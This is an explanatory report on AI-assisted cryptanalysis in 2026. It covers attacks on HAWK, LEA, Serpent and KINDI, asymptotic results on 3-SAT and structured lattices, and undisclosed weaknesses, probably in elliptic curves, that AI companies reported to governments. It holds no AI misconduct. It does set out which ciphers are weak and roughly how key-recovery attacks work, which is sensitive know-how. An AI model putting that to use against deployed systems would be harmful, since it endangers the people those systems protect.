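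Human cryptanalysts make claims that fail too. *Cryptanalysis of HAWK* (Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues, June 2026) presented an algorithm that would recover HAWK keys in polynomial time if four assumptions about numbers held. That would have been a much worse break than Anthropic's, which still takes exponential time. The researchers later said that their algorithm appears to take longer than polynomial time. An announcement of an AI attack therefore deserves much more confidence if it comes with code that recovers keys.

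### Less famous targets

After the first two attacks, Anthropic used Mythos to attack other ciphers. The most striking result is an attack on 13-round LEA that takes one hour on a desktop computer. It needs fewer than 2^30 encrypted inputs, while the best earlier attack used 2^98 pairs of chosen inputs. Anthropic is more confident in this result than in the one on AES because it can test the attack by picking a random key and checking that the attack recovers it. In July, however, it did not yet know why some keys are harder to recover than others.

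Mythos also found a practical attack on six of the 32 rounds of Serpent, which competed against AES to become the US standard in the late 1990s. The previously published attack on six rounds needed more than 2^70 pairs of inputs and 2^90 decryptions. The full cipher has 26 more rounds, so the new attack doesn't threaten its users. Mythos improved existing attacks on three other designs, the Salsa20 cipher and the hash functions Poseidon and SHA-1, by less than a factor of ten. The improvement on Poseidon was that small even though its clean algebraic form ought to make it one of the easier targets.

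AI has broken some schemes at full strength, including SpoC, whose key an attacker can recover after two requests, and KINDI, a lattice-based key-agreement scheme that NIST eliminated early in its post-quantum competition. Fluri and colleagues report that Mythos 5 used KINDI's own code to determine how the holder of a private key would respond to specially prepared ciphertexts, then reconstructed the key from those responses. The attack exposed a mistake, apparently never reported before, in the published proof that KINDI could withstand attackers who submit ciphertexts of their choice.

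The HAWK attack made the underlying problem easier to solve, whereas KINDI failed because its designers had wrongly concluded that it was as strong as the problem it relied on. Designers can often repair that kind of mistake without abandoning the mathematics. But cryptographers trust many systems because of long proofs that few people have read closely, and AI can check such proofs cheaply.

### An old letter and a larger factoring record

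Two results from the autumn attracted attention as codebreaking, though neither involved a new attack on modern cryptography. In one, TechRadar's *Is it suspicious that such an obvious thing wasn't discovered* reports, the engineer Carter Church used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to read a coded letter from 1809 that was held in an online archive. In the letter, one of Napoleon's generals gave the positions of French and allied troops. The result reveals little about AES, because codes worked out by hand tend to preserve patterns of the underlying language, which modern ciphers are designed largely to remove.

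The other result was the factoring of RSA-896, a 270-digit number, in September, sixteen days after the factoring of RSA-260. Birch stresses that it used an existing algorithm, which AI coding agents had rewritten for a large group of graphics processors, and took no new mathematics.

The standard method for numbers of this size, the number field sieve, looks for two squares that differ by a multiple of the number. For example, 3,233 is 3,249 − 16, or 57² − 4². That equals (57 − 4) × (57 + 4), so the factors are 53 and 61. Nobody could find such a pair directly for a 270-digit number, so the sieve collects an immense number of partial relations and combines them. Processors can collect these relations independently, so someone who is good at organizing computers can factor larger numbers with the same mathematics.

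Better organization can still help attackers factor somewhat larger keys. RSA-896 took about 30 years of processor time. By the usual formula for the sieve's running time, a 1,024-bit key takes about 30 times as much work, so it might need around 900 processor-years. Three thousand processors could do that in about four months if the final stage, which is harder to divide up, kept pace. That is a serious concern for anyone who still protects something valuable with a 1,024-bit key. A 2,048-bit key would need something like a trillion processor-years, which better organization could not make feasible.

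### Which schemes gave way

The table sorts the main targets by how much study they had received, starting with the least.

| Target | Published | Scrutiny before the AI result | Use | What AI achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KINDI | 2017 | Light | None | Recovered keys at full strength |
| SpoC | 2019 | Light | None | Recovered keys at full strength |
| HAWK | 2022 | Two rounds of NIST review | None | Recovered keys of the challenge version; theoretical break of larger ones |
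| LEA | 2013 | Moderate | International standard for small devices | Practical attack on 13 of 24 rounds |
| Serpent | 1998 | Heavy | Limited | Practical attack on 6 of 32 rounds |
| AES-128 | 1998 | Very heavy | Almost everywhere | Theoretical attack on 7 of 10 rounds |
| RSA | 1977 | Very heavy | Almost everywhere | Factored an 896-bit number by a known method |

All the schemes that failed at full strength were unused, partly because standards bodies hold competitions to weed out weak schemes before anyone relies on them. Scrutiny seems to protect a scheme more than age does. KINDI is older than HAWK but was broken more severely, while RSA and AES have held up because people have kept attacking them.

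The size of the improvements follows a similar pattern. AI reduced the work needed for the best attack by a factor of 2^8 to 2^10 on AES and at least 2^22 on HAWK-256. On 13-round LEA, the old attack took 2^86 steps. The new one takes about 2^45, assuming it runs for an hour on a desktop computer that does ten billion steps a second, so the gain was a factor of around 2^41. These results fit the idea that AI gains most on schemes that people have studied least, but there are only three of them, and all come from one company's model.

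The table leaves out any attacks that companies have kept secret. Anthropic consulted the US government and industry before releasing even the July results, which were the strongest attacks it had at the time. The public record would therefore look reassuring about deployed cryptography even if companies had privately found serious attacks on it.

Even taken at face value, the record is less reassuring for the ciphers in the middle of the table, which are used in real products but have been studied by few people. Anthropic thinks that many of the ciphers protecting modern systems have had less attention than they deserve and may contain weaknesses that language models will soon find. The attacks published so far pose little risk to a bank that uses AES, but a manufacturer that chose an obscure cipher to save battery power in a wireless lock or medical sensor has more reason to check how many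 rounds the cipher has beyond those that known attacks can break.

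## Faster algorithms in theory and why they may not matter in practice

Some of the most celebrated AI results of autumn 2026 are asymptotic, meaning that they describe how running time grows as inputs become very large. Unlike the attack on HAWK-256, which comes with code that recovers keys in a few hours, they include nothing that anybody could usefully run. The two that matter most here are the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October and Anthropic's quantum algorithm for structured lattices in November.

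### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The hypothesis is about a puzzle called 3-SAT, which has n variables, each either true or false, and a list of rules that each involve at most three variables, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to find a setting of the variables that satisfies every rule. Trying every setting takes 2^n steps. The best older methods take roughly 1.3^n, so adding about three variables doubles the number of steps.

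In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that, for some fixed δ greater than zero, every method needs at least 2^(δn) steps to solve the hardest 3-SAT puzzles with n variables. With a better method, the work might double with every fifty extra variables instead of every five, but it would always double after some fixed number. Hundreds of proofs that other problems are hard have assumed this hypothesis, according to *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026).

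OpenAI's model found an algorithm for which no fixed number of extra variables always doubles the work. OpenAI posted the proof on October 17 and announced it nine days later. If each variable appears in only a few rules, the algorithm takes at most about 2^(Cn/√log n) steps, where n is the number of variables and C is a constant. The number of extra variables that doubles the work grows in proportion to √log n, which increases without limit but very slowly. If C were 1, that number would be about 4 for a puzzle with a million variables and about 14 for one with 10^80 variables, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe.

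*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one version of the method. A puzzle is much easier to solve if it splits into parts that share no rules. Two separate groups of 50 variables take 2 × 2^50 trials, while a single group of 100 takes 2^100. Hard puzzles don't split like this, so the algorithm creates a family of related puzzles, one for each value of a number T, with the original at T = 0. At certain other values, the puzzle nearly splits, which makes it faster to count the settings that obey every rule. This count follows a polynomial curve as T changes, so the algorithm can calculate the count at those values and extend the curve back to T = 0.

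Their small example has two rules, "A or B" and "B or C". Five of the eight possible settings satisfy both. The puzzle doesn't split, because both rules mention B. Suppose B in the second rule is replaced with a blend of B and C, in proportions 1 − T and T. At T = 1 that rule becomes "C or C", and the puzzle splits. Three settings of A and B satisfy the first rule and one setting of C satisfies the second, so the count is 3 × 1 = 3. For any T the count is 5 − 2T, which is a straight line, so an algorithm can use the line's height and slope at T = 1 to recover the true answer, 5, at T = 0. In a large puzzle, working out the slopes and dealing with the rules that still connect different groups takes an enormous amount of work.

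### When the algorithm starts to help

OpenAI's paper does not state how large a puzzle must be before the algorithm saves any time. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider worked this out from the algorithm's settings. The version with the best bound uses exhaustive search on every puzzle with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses (rules), a number with 39,457 digits. The other version does so on puzzles with fewer than 2^(10^10) variables. Szeider also checked the statement that the computer-verified proof establishes and found that it correctly expresses a somewhat weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis.

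Dias and Lima asked instead when the proof guarantees that the algorithm takes fewer than 2^n steps. The answer depends heavily on the hidden constant C. For 3-SAT puzzles in general, the guarantee becomes useful above about 10^32 variables if C is 2, 10^126 if C is 3, and 10^3517 if C is 10. For random puzzles of the hardest kind, they calculated that the constant is about 600,000.

Anthropic published its own refutation the same month, with a different algorithm. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) calculated how large a puzzle must be before this algorithm overtakes the best existing methods, and then used Claude models to improve it. For puzzles with as many clauses as variables, a few weeks' work lowered the crossover from about 2^33858 clauses to about 2^420, which is still far more than the number of atoms in the universe. Majdoddin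 also proved that no algorithm built on the same general plan can help with 3-SAT as a whole below about 2^6000 variables, however well it is tuned.

3-SAT matters to cryptanalysis because an attacker can turn the search for an encryption key into a 3-SAT puzzle. The attacker takes a message and its encryption, assigns a variable to each bit of the key and each intermediate result, and writes rules that require each step of the cipher to be computed correctly. A solution then reveals the key. Testing one AES-128 key takes around 30,000 gates, so the puzzle has around 30,000 variables. OpenAI's algorithm would try all of the variables' possible settings, about 2^30000. An attacker who tried every key instead would need only 2^128 attempts.

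Even a stronger result might be harmless. Brunner and colleagues argue that an older and weaker belief, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, remains plausible. They prove it is equivalent to the claim that no method solves 3-SAT in about 2^(n^c) steps for any c less than 1. A method that took 2^√n steps would refute this hypothesis too and be a far bigger breakthrough than the October results. But on the AES puzzle it would take about 2^173 steps, which is slower than trying every key.

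### Small savings and a proof about factoring

Two other hardness assumptions were disproved in October, by much smaller margins. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, and computer scientists believed it needs essentially n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem asks for the shortest route between every pair of places on a map with n places, and they believed it needs essentially n³ steps. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams reduced the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995 by simplifying and strengthening a proof that an internal Anthropic model had produced.

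Even with no hidden constants, the new 3SUM method would save under 2% of the work on a list of a billion numbers. It would halve the work only for lists of more than 2^1250 numbers. The result matters to theorists because people had assumed that the exponent in the running time could not fall below 2, but it will not make anyone's software noticeably faster.

Factoring is the opposite case, where a method worked for decades without a full proof. The usual running-time estimate for the number field sieve depended on the assumption that certain numbers it generates break up into small primes about as often as random numbers do. Google has published papers that prove the running time, but they don't make the sieve faster, so factoring an RSA key with it takes as much computation as before. Estimates for 2048-bit keys will still depend on extrapolating from real factorizations such as RSA-896,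 because the running-time formula contains a term that becomes negligible only as the numbers grow.

### The structure in ML-KEM

Anthropic's lattice result is closer to deployed encryption, because ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on this type of problem for their security. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic used unreleased Claude models to produce the result and shared drafts with outside cryptographers and the US government on November 16. The company published the papers on November 30.

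The underlying problem, solving linear equations with small random errors added, is called learning with errors (LWE). In the plain version, every coefficient is an independent random number, so four equations in four unknowns need 16 random numbers.

Ring-LWE needs only four. If the first equation has coefficients 1, 2, 3 and 4, the others come from moving each number one place to the right, and changing the sign of the number that falls off the end and returns at the front:

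| Equation | Coefficients |
|---|---|
| First | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Second | −4, 1, 2, 3 |
| Third | −3, −4, 1, 2 |
| Fourth | −2, −3, −4, 1 |

This is the same as multiplying polynomials under the rule that x⁴ equals −1. The size of the block, here 4, is the ring's degree, n. Module-LWE arranges several such blocks in a square grid, each with fresh random numbers. The number of blocks along each side is the rank, k, and Ring-LWE is the case where k is 1.

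ML-KEM-512, the smallest version of ML-KEM, uses a two-by-two grid of blocks with n = 256. It has 512 unknowns and needs 1,024 random coefficients, where plain LWE would need 262,144. The pattern also makes the arithmetic much faster. Until November, the best attacks could barely exploit the pattern, so designers could treat it as having almost no effect on security.

### What Anthropic's algorithm does

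Anthropic's algorithm uses the pattern and would run on a large quantum computer. If k stays fixed, its running time grows like n raised to a power of log n. This quasi-polynomial growth is faster than any polynomial in n but slower than any exponential. Earlier attacks took exponential time.

On November 30, before the paper was out, Aaronson wrote that cryptographers could no longer consider Ring-LWE and Module-LWE hard for quantum computers. The paper then supplied a detail that changed the picture considerably. As Tsai (2026) records in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, Aaronson added an update explaining that the cost also grows exponentially with a polynomial in the rank. The effect on real encryption, he wrote, might depend strongly on whether anybody can improve that part. CIRG gives the whole running time as roughly

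n^(poly(k) × log n),

where poly(k) stands for some polynomial in k.

Some invented constants make it easier to see what such a formula means. Suppose an old attack takes 2^(n/4) steps and a new, quasi-polynomial one takes 2^(20(log₂ n)²):

| n | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^64 | 2^1280 |
| 1,024 | 2^256 | 2^2000 |
| 4,096 | 2^1024 | 2^2880 |
| 15,500 | 2^3875 | 2^3875 |
| 65,536 | 2^16384 | 2^5120 |

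The new attack is faster only when the key length n exceeds roughly 15,500. At that length, both attacks would take 2^3875 steps, far too many to carry out. The new attack mainly weakens the usual remedy of choosing longer keys. Increasing n from 15,500 to 65,536 would multiply the old attack's exponent by more than four, but would raise the new attack's exponent by only about a third.

The crossover also depends heavily on the constant. If somebody reduced the 20 to 2, the new attack would be faster for n above about 720. If they reduced it to 1, both attacks would take 2^64 steps at n = 256. So a reader who knows only that an attack is quasi-polynomial knows almost nothing about whether a particular key is safe.

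### Why a fixed n of 256 matters

All three versions of ML-KEM use n = 256. The stronger versions increase k from 2 to 3 and then 4, and ML-DSA also uses larger grids for more strength. Anthropic's algorithm gains its advantage as n grows, but it needs much more computation as k grows. Moving to a stronger version of ML-KEM therefore makes this attack harder, because it raises k without changing n.

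FN-DSA, the forthcoming standard based on the Falcon signature scheme, is different because its larger version gains security by raising n from 512 to 1,024. This change would about double the exponent in the running time of an ordinary exponential attack. If the exponent instead depends on (log₂ n)², it would rise from 81 to 100 times some constant, or by 23%. Ryan includes FN-DSA among the standards whose strength cryptographers should reassess. If the algorithm works as well on FN-DSA's kind of lattice, the standard is more exposed in principle, but 1,024 is still tiny compared with the degrees at which Ryan expects the attack to help.

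The small value of n doesn't protect ML-KEM by itself. The base-2 logarithm of 256 is 8, so if the rest of the exponent were 1, an attack would take only 256^8 = 2^64 operations, which is alarmingly few. The rest of the exponent is evidently much larger, since CIRG puts the number of quantum operations needed to attack ML-KEM-512 far above 2^1000. Leaving aside the smaller factors that the formula ignores, the full exponent must be at least 125, because 256^125 = 2^1000, so the 8 must be multiplied by well over 15.

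CIRG made assumptions that favour the attacker and used AI models to help optimize the attack before estimating how many operations it would need. The estimate is well above 2^1000, and even 2^1000 operations would take a machine doing a trillion a second more than 10^281 years. Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) describes the running time as longer than the life of the galaxy, which greatly understates it.

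The attack would also have to improve greatly just to match existing methods. NIST intends ML-KEM-512 to be at least as hard to break as AES-128, and breaking AES-128 takes about 2^143 gates on an ordinary computer. The new attack's exponent would have to fall by more than a factor of seven to reach that figure, and quantum operations are likely to require far more resources than ordinary ones. This is why CIRG could call the result important and still advise organizations to keep moving to post-quantum cryptography.

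### Better news for unstructured lattices

Anthropic's algorithm offers no advantage on ordinary computers, and it depends on the structure in Ring-LWE and Module-LWE. Anthropic did not find a better attack on mainstream unstructured schemes. That result and the company's three companion papers strengthen the case for using these schemes, although they are slower and less compact than structured ones.

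The July attack on HAWK is further evidence for this. HAWK also used a structured lattice, and the attack exploited a symmetry that an unstructured lattice would not have had. The two attacks use different methods, and only the one on HAWK runs on ordinary computers, but within five months Claude models had found two ways to exploit extra algebraic structure, both of which specialists had missed. This is a reasonable argument for accepting the extra overhead of unstructured lattices to protect secrets that must last for decades, but a weaker one for immediately replacing ML-KEM in web browsers, since the practical attacks on it are no better than in October.

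### Slightly faster attacks on ordinary computers

CIRG also mentions recent attacks on structured lattices that use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. These attacks run on ordinary computers in slightly subexponential time, meaning the exponent in their running time grows a little more slowly than the size of the problem.

The attacks probably follow the same general idea as the AES example. An attacker can express noisy equations as a satisfiability puzzle and run the new algorithm on it. The pattern in a structured lattice lets a computer check a proposed solution in fewer steps, which makes the puzzle smaller. This may be why the attacks apply to structured lattices in particular. But an attack that uses OpenAI's algorithm unchanged would have the same thresholds, so on any puzzle small enough to write down, the supposedly faster part would be exhaustive search.

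"Slightly subexponential" attacks on LWE are not new, either. Paul Kirchner and Pierre-Alain Fouque claimed one in 2015, for narrow errors and an attacker with enough equations, according to *Wagner's Algorithm Provably Runs in Subexponential Time for SIS∞* (Ducas, Engelberts and Loyer, 2025), which proves a similar result for a related lattice problem. NIST adopted ML-KEM between the two papers, because designers choose key sizes by estimating how much computation the best attacks need at those sizes, and these methods did not make real keys practical to break.

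### How often impractical attacks become practical

CIRG thinks it is reasonable to expect the lattice attack to improve soon, and Aaronson has given a similar warning. Attacks on other cryptography have improved before. In 2005 Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues announced a way to find two inputs with the same SHA-1 fingerprint in about 2^69 steps, rather than the 2^80 it was supposed to take. At first the attack needed too much computing power for anyone to run it. By 2017 researchers had reduced the work to about 2^63 steps, and a team from Google and the Dutch research institute CWI published two different files with the same fingerprint.

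In lattice cryptanalysis, an algorithm that was at first faster only in theory later became faster in practice. In 2001 Miklós Ajtai, Ravi Kumar and D. Sivakumar proposed sieving, a method for finding the shortest vector in a lattice. Sieving was asymptotically faster than enumeration, the usual method, but slower on any lattice that people could handle. Researchers kept improving it, and by 2019 it was setting the records for this problem. Cryptographers now estimate the strength of lattice schemes from how much computation sieving would need to break them.

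The closest precedent for a quasi-polynomial attack became practical much faster. In 2013 Razvan Barbulescu, Pierrick Gaudry, Antoine Joux and Emmanuel Thomé found a quasi-polynomial algorithm for discrete logarithms in a special family of number systems. Within about a year, other researchers used closely related techniques to solve a problem from a system that was supposed to offer 128 bits of security, and cryptographers abandoned that family. The techniques did not extend to the elliptic curves that protect most web traffic, because they relied on special features of the abandoned number systems.

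Other theoretical advances have also had little practical effect. In 2011 Andrey Bogdanov, Dmitry Khovratovich and Christian Rechberger found an attack on full AES-128 that takes about 2^126 steps, about a quarter as many as trying every key. Fifteen years later, no published attack on the full cipher is dramatically better. In 1990 Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd published a method for multiplying large grids of numbers that held the asymptotic record for two decades, but programmers never adopted it for practical software because its constant factors are enormous.

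Some claimed advances turn out to be wrong. *Beyond LWE* (2026) reports that in April 2024 Yilei Chen claimed to have a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for certain versions of plain LWE. If correct, it would have undermined schemes based on unstructured lattices as well. Two researchers independently found a bug in the ninth step, Chen could not fix it, and he withdrew the claim that month.

*Beyond LWE* traces attacks on binary Goppa codes, the error-correcting codes behind the 1978 McEliece encryption scheme. An algorithm found in 2024 can distinguish these codes from random ones in subexponential time, and by 2026 that line of work had led to a quasi-polynomial result. This is rapid progress against a scheme that had a reputation for being exceptionally conservative, but it is unclear how far the attacks will improve.

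These cases don't give a reliable success rate. People remember the impractical attacks that later worked and forget most of the ones that didn't, so any list from memory will make improvement look too common. The cases do suggest that it matters how far an attack is from practical at the start. The SHA-1 attack needed about a 64-fold reduction in computation, along with faster hardware. Anthropic's attack would need a reduction of more than 2^857-fold just to reach 2^143 operations. Ordinary tuning doesn't achieve that, but a new idea about the rank might, because changing the rank changes the exponent.

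Impractical attacks don't always give warning of practical ones, either. SIKE fell to an attack that worked on a laptop almost immediately. Rainbow, a finalist in NIST's signature competition, also fell in 2022, when Ward Beullens showed how to recover a key at its lowest security level in an average of 53 hours on a laptop. Anyone waiting for a theoretical attack to improve gradually would have had little time to react.

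AI could shorten the time it takes to improve a theoretical result, as Majdoddin's work with Claude did within a month. For ML-KEM-512, the most important number to track is the multiplier, which is above 15 in CIRG's estimate. If it fell to about 2, the attack would take roughly 2^128 quantum operations, and cryptographers would have to compare it seriously with known attacks. An attacker would still need a quantum computer far larger than any that exists.

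## Weaknesses reported to governments but not published

Two days after Anthropic published its lattice papers, the US government announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in cryptography already in use. These findings are separate from those in the papers, and nobody has published them. Outsiders have a few official statements, some leaks and the behaviour of people who know more than they can reveal. This is enough to be fairly sure the companies found something real, but it gives little idea of how dangerous it is.

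### What governments and companies have said

The NSA, the White House's cyber office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued the first statement on December 2, 2026. They said that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries that "impact the security of some cryptography currently in use". In consultation with the companies, they assessed that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography".

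The NSA sounded more worried in a separate press release that day, addressed to the owners of national security systems, such as those that hold classified information. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes the agency as saying that the discoveries, alongside quantum computing, present "a significant threat". That night Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Oracle joined Anthropic and OpenAI in endorsing the government's advice. OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* is two sentences long and mentions no discovery.

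Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was more direct. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists on December 3 that the discovery was new and valid, and "not in the same ballpark" as the lattice research. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that he would not identify the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers. Later that day NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's reported research and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Soghoian points out that this statement seems to cover only the lattice papers, so it left open whether the private findings affected those standards.

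Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement on December 5, two days after the *Financial Times* identified them as the source of the findings (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). They said their researchers had separately found the weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so better code would not remove them. They don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers.

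The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, and their critical systems sooner.

Nobody has officially named an affected algorithm, but the findings very probably concern the older public-key schemes (RSA, elliptic curves or their close relatives). The recommended remedy is post-quantum cryptography, which replaces key exchange and signatures but leaves AES and ordinary hash functions in place, so a weakness in AES would call for different advice.

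### The rumours of November

By December 2 people had been guessing for a week. Anthropic had shared its lattice results with outside cryptographers on November 16, and the news had spread. Around Thanksgiving (November 26), Aaronson wrote that he was "virtually certain" the AI laboratories were withholding one or more major discoveries in cryptography. According to Recht, somebody tweeted a rumour on Friday, November 27, that an AI company had cracked 2,048-bit RSA, the *Guardian* ran a headline on Saturday about revelations that "could cause global chaos", and Elon Musk endorsed the RSA rumour on Sunday.

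Jokes added to the alarm. Recht posted one about complexity classes, which are families of problems such as P and NP, and worried readers asked Grok, Musk's chatbot, to tell them they would be safe. Shkreli's prank about P = BQP followed a few days later.

Aaronson claimed less than the headlines suggested. In his imaginary phone call of November 27, he said he had specific information that the laboratories would soon release a major theoretical result, which would not endanger any system in use. The lattice papers appeared three days later and fitted that description. He had only rumours about dangerous breaks, which he took seriously partly because many earlier rumours, about mathematical breakthroughs at the laboratories, had proved correct. But the laboratories were eager to announce those breakthroughs, so the accuracy of the earlier rumours is a poor guide to the accuracy of rumours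 about breaks the laboratories would want to hide.

Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who knew about the lattice results, posted a hash of the main paper's title so that he could later prove he had known it. Aaronson describes how Michael DeBono then used AI models to guess plausible titles until one produced the same hash. This worked because the title was too easy to guess, not because the hash function was broken. People who know about the unpublished weaknesses therefore have good reason to avoid hints of any kind.

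On December 1 Recht accused AI companies, cryptocurrency promoters and theoretical computer scientists of irresponsibly spreading rumours. He wrote that the rumoured result was an algorithm that needs a quantum computer larger than the universe. He argued that Anthropic could have published it immediately without harming anyone, and that withholding it had caused needless panic.

Aaronson had answered similar critics the day before. He wrote that he had "refused to lie" when readers asked him directly, and that he had told them which parts were only rumour. But like Recht, he didn't understand why Anthropic had not released the paper once the rumours started.

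Recht was right that no public evidence supported the RSA rumour, and the NSA's continued acceptance of RSA is evidence against it. But he treated the lattice papers as the only discoveries, and the government announced the others the next day. Aaronson's "one or more" was more accurate, but he is only partly vindicated. He could not tell the true rumours from the false ones, and nobody has yet confirmed his stronger prediction that some of the hidden algorithms would break systems in use.

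### Clues in the NSA's advice

The NSA also published technical guidance for operators on looking for algorithms that are not on its approved lists, with examples. Valsorda noticed that the examples cover P-256 and Curve25519, the two most widely used 256-bit elliptic curves, but not RSA. He concludes mainly from this that those curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. He also infers that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because a new quantum algorithm would not be a significant threat without a machine to run it on, and the NSA reported no progress on such machines.

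The list could have an innocent explanation. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, note that the NSA does not claim anyone has broken or weakened these algorithms, and that it had not approved any of them for national security systems. The timing may also be partly routine. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that the advice came shortly before an existing January 1 deadline in the NSA's migration plan.

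People have read too much into the NSA's advice before. As Bellovin recounts on SMBlog, the agency urged everyone in 2005 to move from RSA to elliptic curves. In 2015, citing quantum computers, it told those who had not yet moved to save their money and wait for post-quantum algorithms. Some cryptographers wondered whether the NSA had secretly broken elliptic curves, but no such attack came to light in the next decade.

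The NSA's departures from its usual practice are better evidence. It allows 2,048-bit RSA keys in some older systems, although they fall below its usual minimum and are weaker than P-256 by standard estimates. If the NSA were only enforcing a minimum strength, it would have no obvious reason to be stricter about P-256, though some old equipment may support only RSA. The NSA also now accepts a hybrid of ML-KEM and Curve25519, after years of recommending against hybrids. Valsorda takes this as a sign of haste, because that hybrid is the most widely available post-quantum option.

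Soghoian adds that Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that P-256 was broken, though Schneier cautioned that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. A weakness in the 256-bit curves is therefore the best-supported guess. By December 4, int08h (2026) was calling this the consensus in *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked*, while admitting to having no idea how bad the weakness was. "Consensus" probably overstates the agreement, since many of the people who agreed were interpreting the same advisory and reading one another's posts.

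### Who knows, and what they want

The people who have spoken publicly differ a great deal in how much they could have seen.

| Who | How they know | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | They made the discoveries | Real weaknesses, but no immediate threat to the public |
| NSA | The companies told it | A significant threat, but not an immediate and widespread one |
| NCSC | The NSA told it, through classified channels | A new and valid discovery |
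| Matthew Prince, Cloudflare | A briefing | "A big deal"; assume it affects RSA and elliptic curves |
| Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA | Unclear | A strategic priority, and no emergency |
| Valsorda | Reading the NSA's advice | 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker |

The first four seem to have got their information from the same two companies, so they are probably not independent sources. If the companies had made a mistake, everyone else would have repeated it unless somebody checked. The NSA employs many mathematicians who could check, and Whitehouse's word "valid" suggests that somebody did. How reliable such a check is depends on the kind of attack, because a subtle speedup is much harder to check than a full break (Green, *some notes about anthropics new results*, 2026).

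Experts without access can't add much evidence either way. Several of them said on December 3 that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*). They were right about the public evidence, but they would have had no evidence even if AI had cracked it. Prince did have access, and his first posts were the most alarming. According to *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026), Prince soon walked them back and told people to follow the NSA's guidelines.

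The companies have reasons to exaggerate their findings. A claim to have weakened the internet's cryptography advertises their models, and outsiders cannot refute an unpublished result. Recht complains that Anthropic ran a scare campaign while its share price soared. But the companies also have reasons to play the findings down, because they would take the blame for a panic and might face demands to restrict their models. Saying that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat helps protect them from this, though it gives up some of the advertising value.

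The NSA also has mixed motives. It has wanted organizations to adopt post-quantum cryptography for years, and a frightening discovery would help persuade them. But it also breaks other countries' codes, and a public warning can make that harder because foreign governments can read it and switch algorithms. The agency is therefore unlikely to have invented or greatly inflated the problem.

Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses and was using them, a question nobody can answer without access to classified information. The US government has a process for deciding whether to reveal security flaws it finds, but Soghoian thinks it favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. Whitehouse called the discovery new, which is slight evidence that the NSA didn't already know, though it might not have shared such a secret with him.

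The agreement between the official statements is also less informative than it looks, because Anthropic and OpenAI consulted the government closely about what to disclose and when, and the government consulted them about how serious the threat was. Only a major disagreement between the companies and the government would have made their public statements conflict.

### What it means that two laboratories found weaknesses

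The companies found weaknesses separately, but they have not said whether they found the same ones. If they did, each company's findings help confirm the other's, and a third laboratory could probably find the same weaknesses. If they found different ones, the findings are less well confirmed, but more weaknesses probably remain undiscovered.

Biologists use the same reasoning to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them, release them and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose each company found three weaknesses. If both found the same three, that suggests there are only about three to find. If they had only one in common, the second company found a third of the first company's weaknesses. This suggests that it found about a third of all the weaknesses, so the total is about nine.

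The estimate would probably be too low, because both companies would tend to find the easiest weaknesses. Their models have also learned from much of the same published mathematics, so the searches were not fully independent. Still, the overlap between their findings is one of the most useful facts the companies could release without describing an attack.

It would also help defenders to know when each company found the weakness. If the second company found it two weeks after the first, defenders should expect others to find it soon, whereas a gap of eight months would give them more time. The companies may be withholding the dates because a rival could use them to estimate how close it is to finding the weakness itself.

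### Actions that cost something

People who can't inspect a claim can look at how people who have inspected it respond. A response is good evidence for the claim if it takes money or effort and would have been unlikely if the claim were false.

Anthropic's decision not to publish passes this test fairly well. The company released its attack on HAWK about a month after telling the designers, and the lattice papers two weeks after sharing them with outside cryptographers. Both releases brought it a good deal of credit. It is giving up similar credit by withholding the new findings, presumably because it thinks they are more dangerous.

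OpenAI also seems to have given up some research. Int08h quotes a November 30 report in *The Information* that Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, had told staff to stop using its AI on problems that might break cryptography. He reportedly warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". Chen was addressing employees, so he was probably not trying to impress the public. But his warning covered factoring, discrete logarithms and lattices, so it doesn't show which of them, if any, had weakened. A cautious manager might also have given the same order before anyone had found a weakness.

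The companies' new migration date of mid-2027 is more ambiguous. It is well ahead of the deadlines in President Trump's June executive order, which gives federal agencies until 2035 to finish, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for their most important systems. But the companies needed to migrate anyway because of quantum computers, and it is easy to promise a date before having to meet it. Britain's NCSC responded more calmly. After learning of the discovery, it called for urgent action but pointed organizations to its existing timelines.

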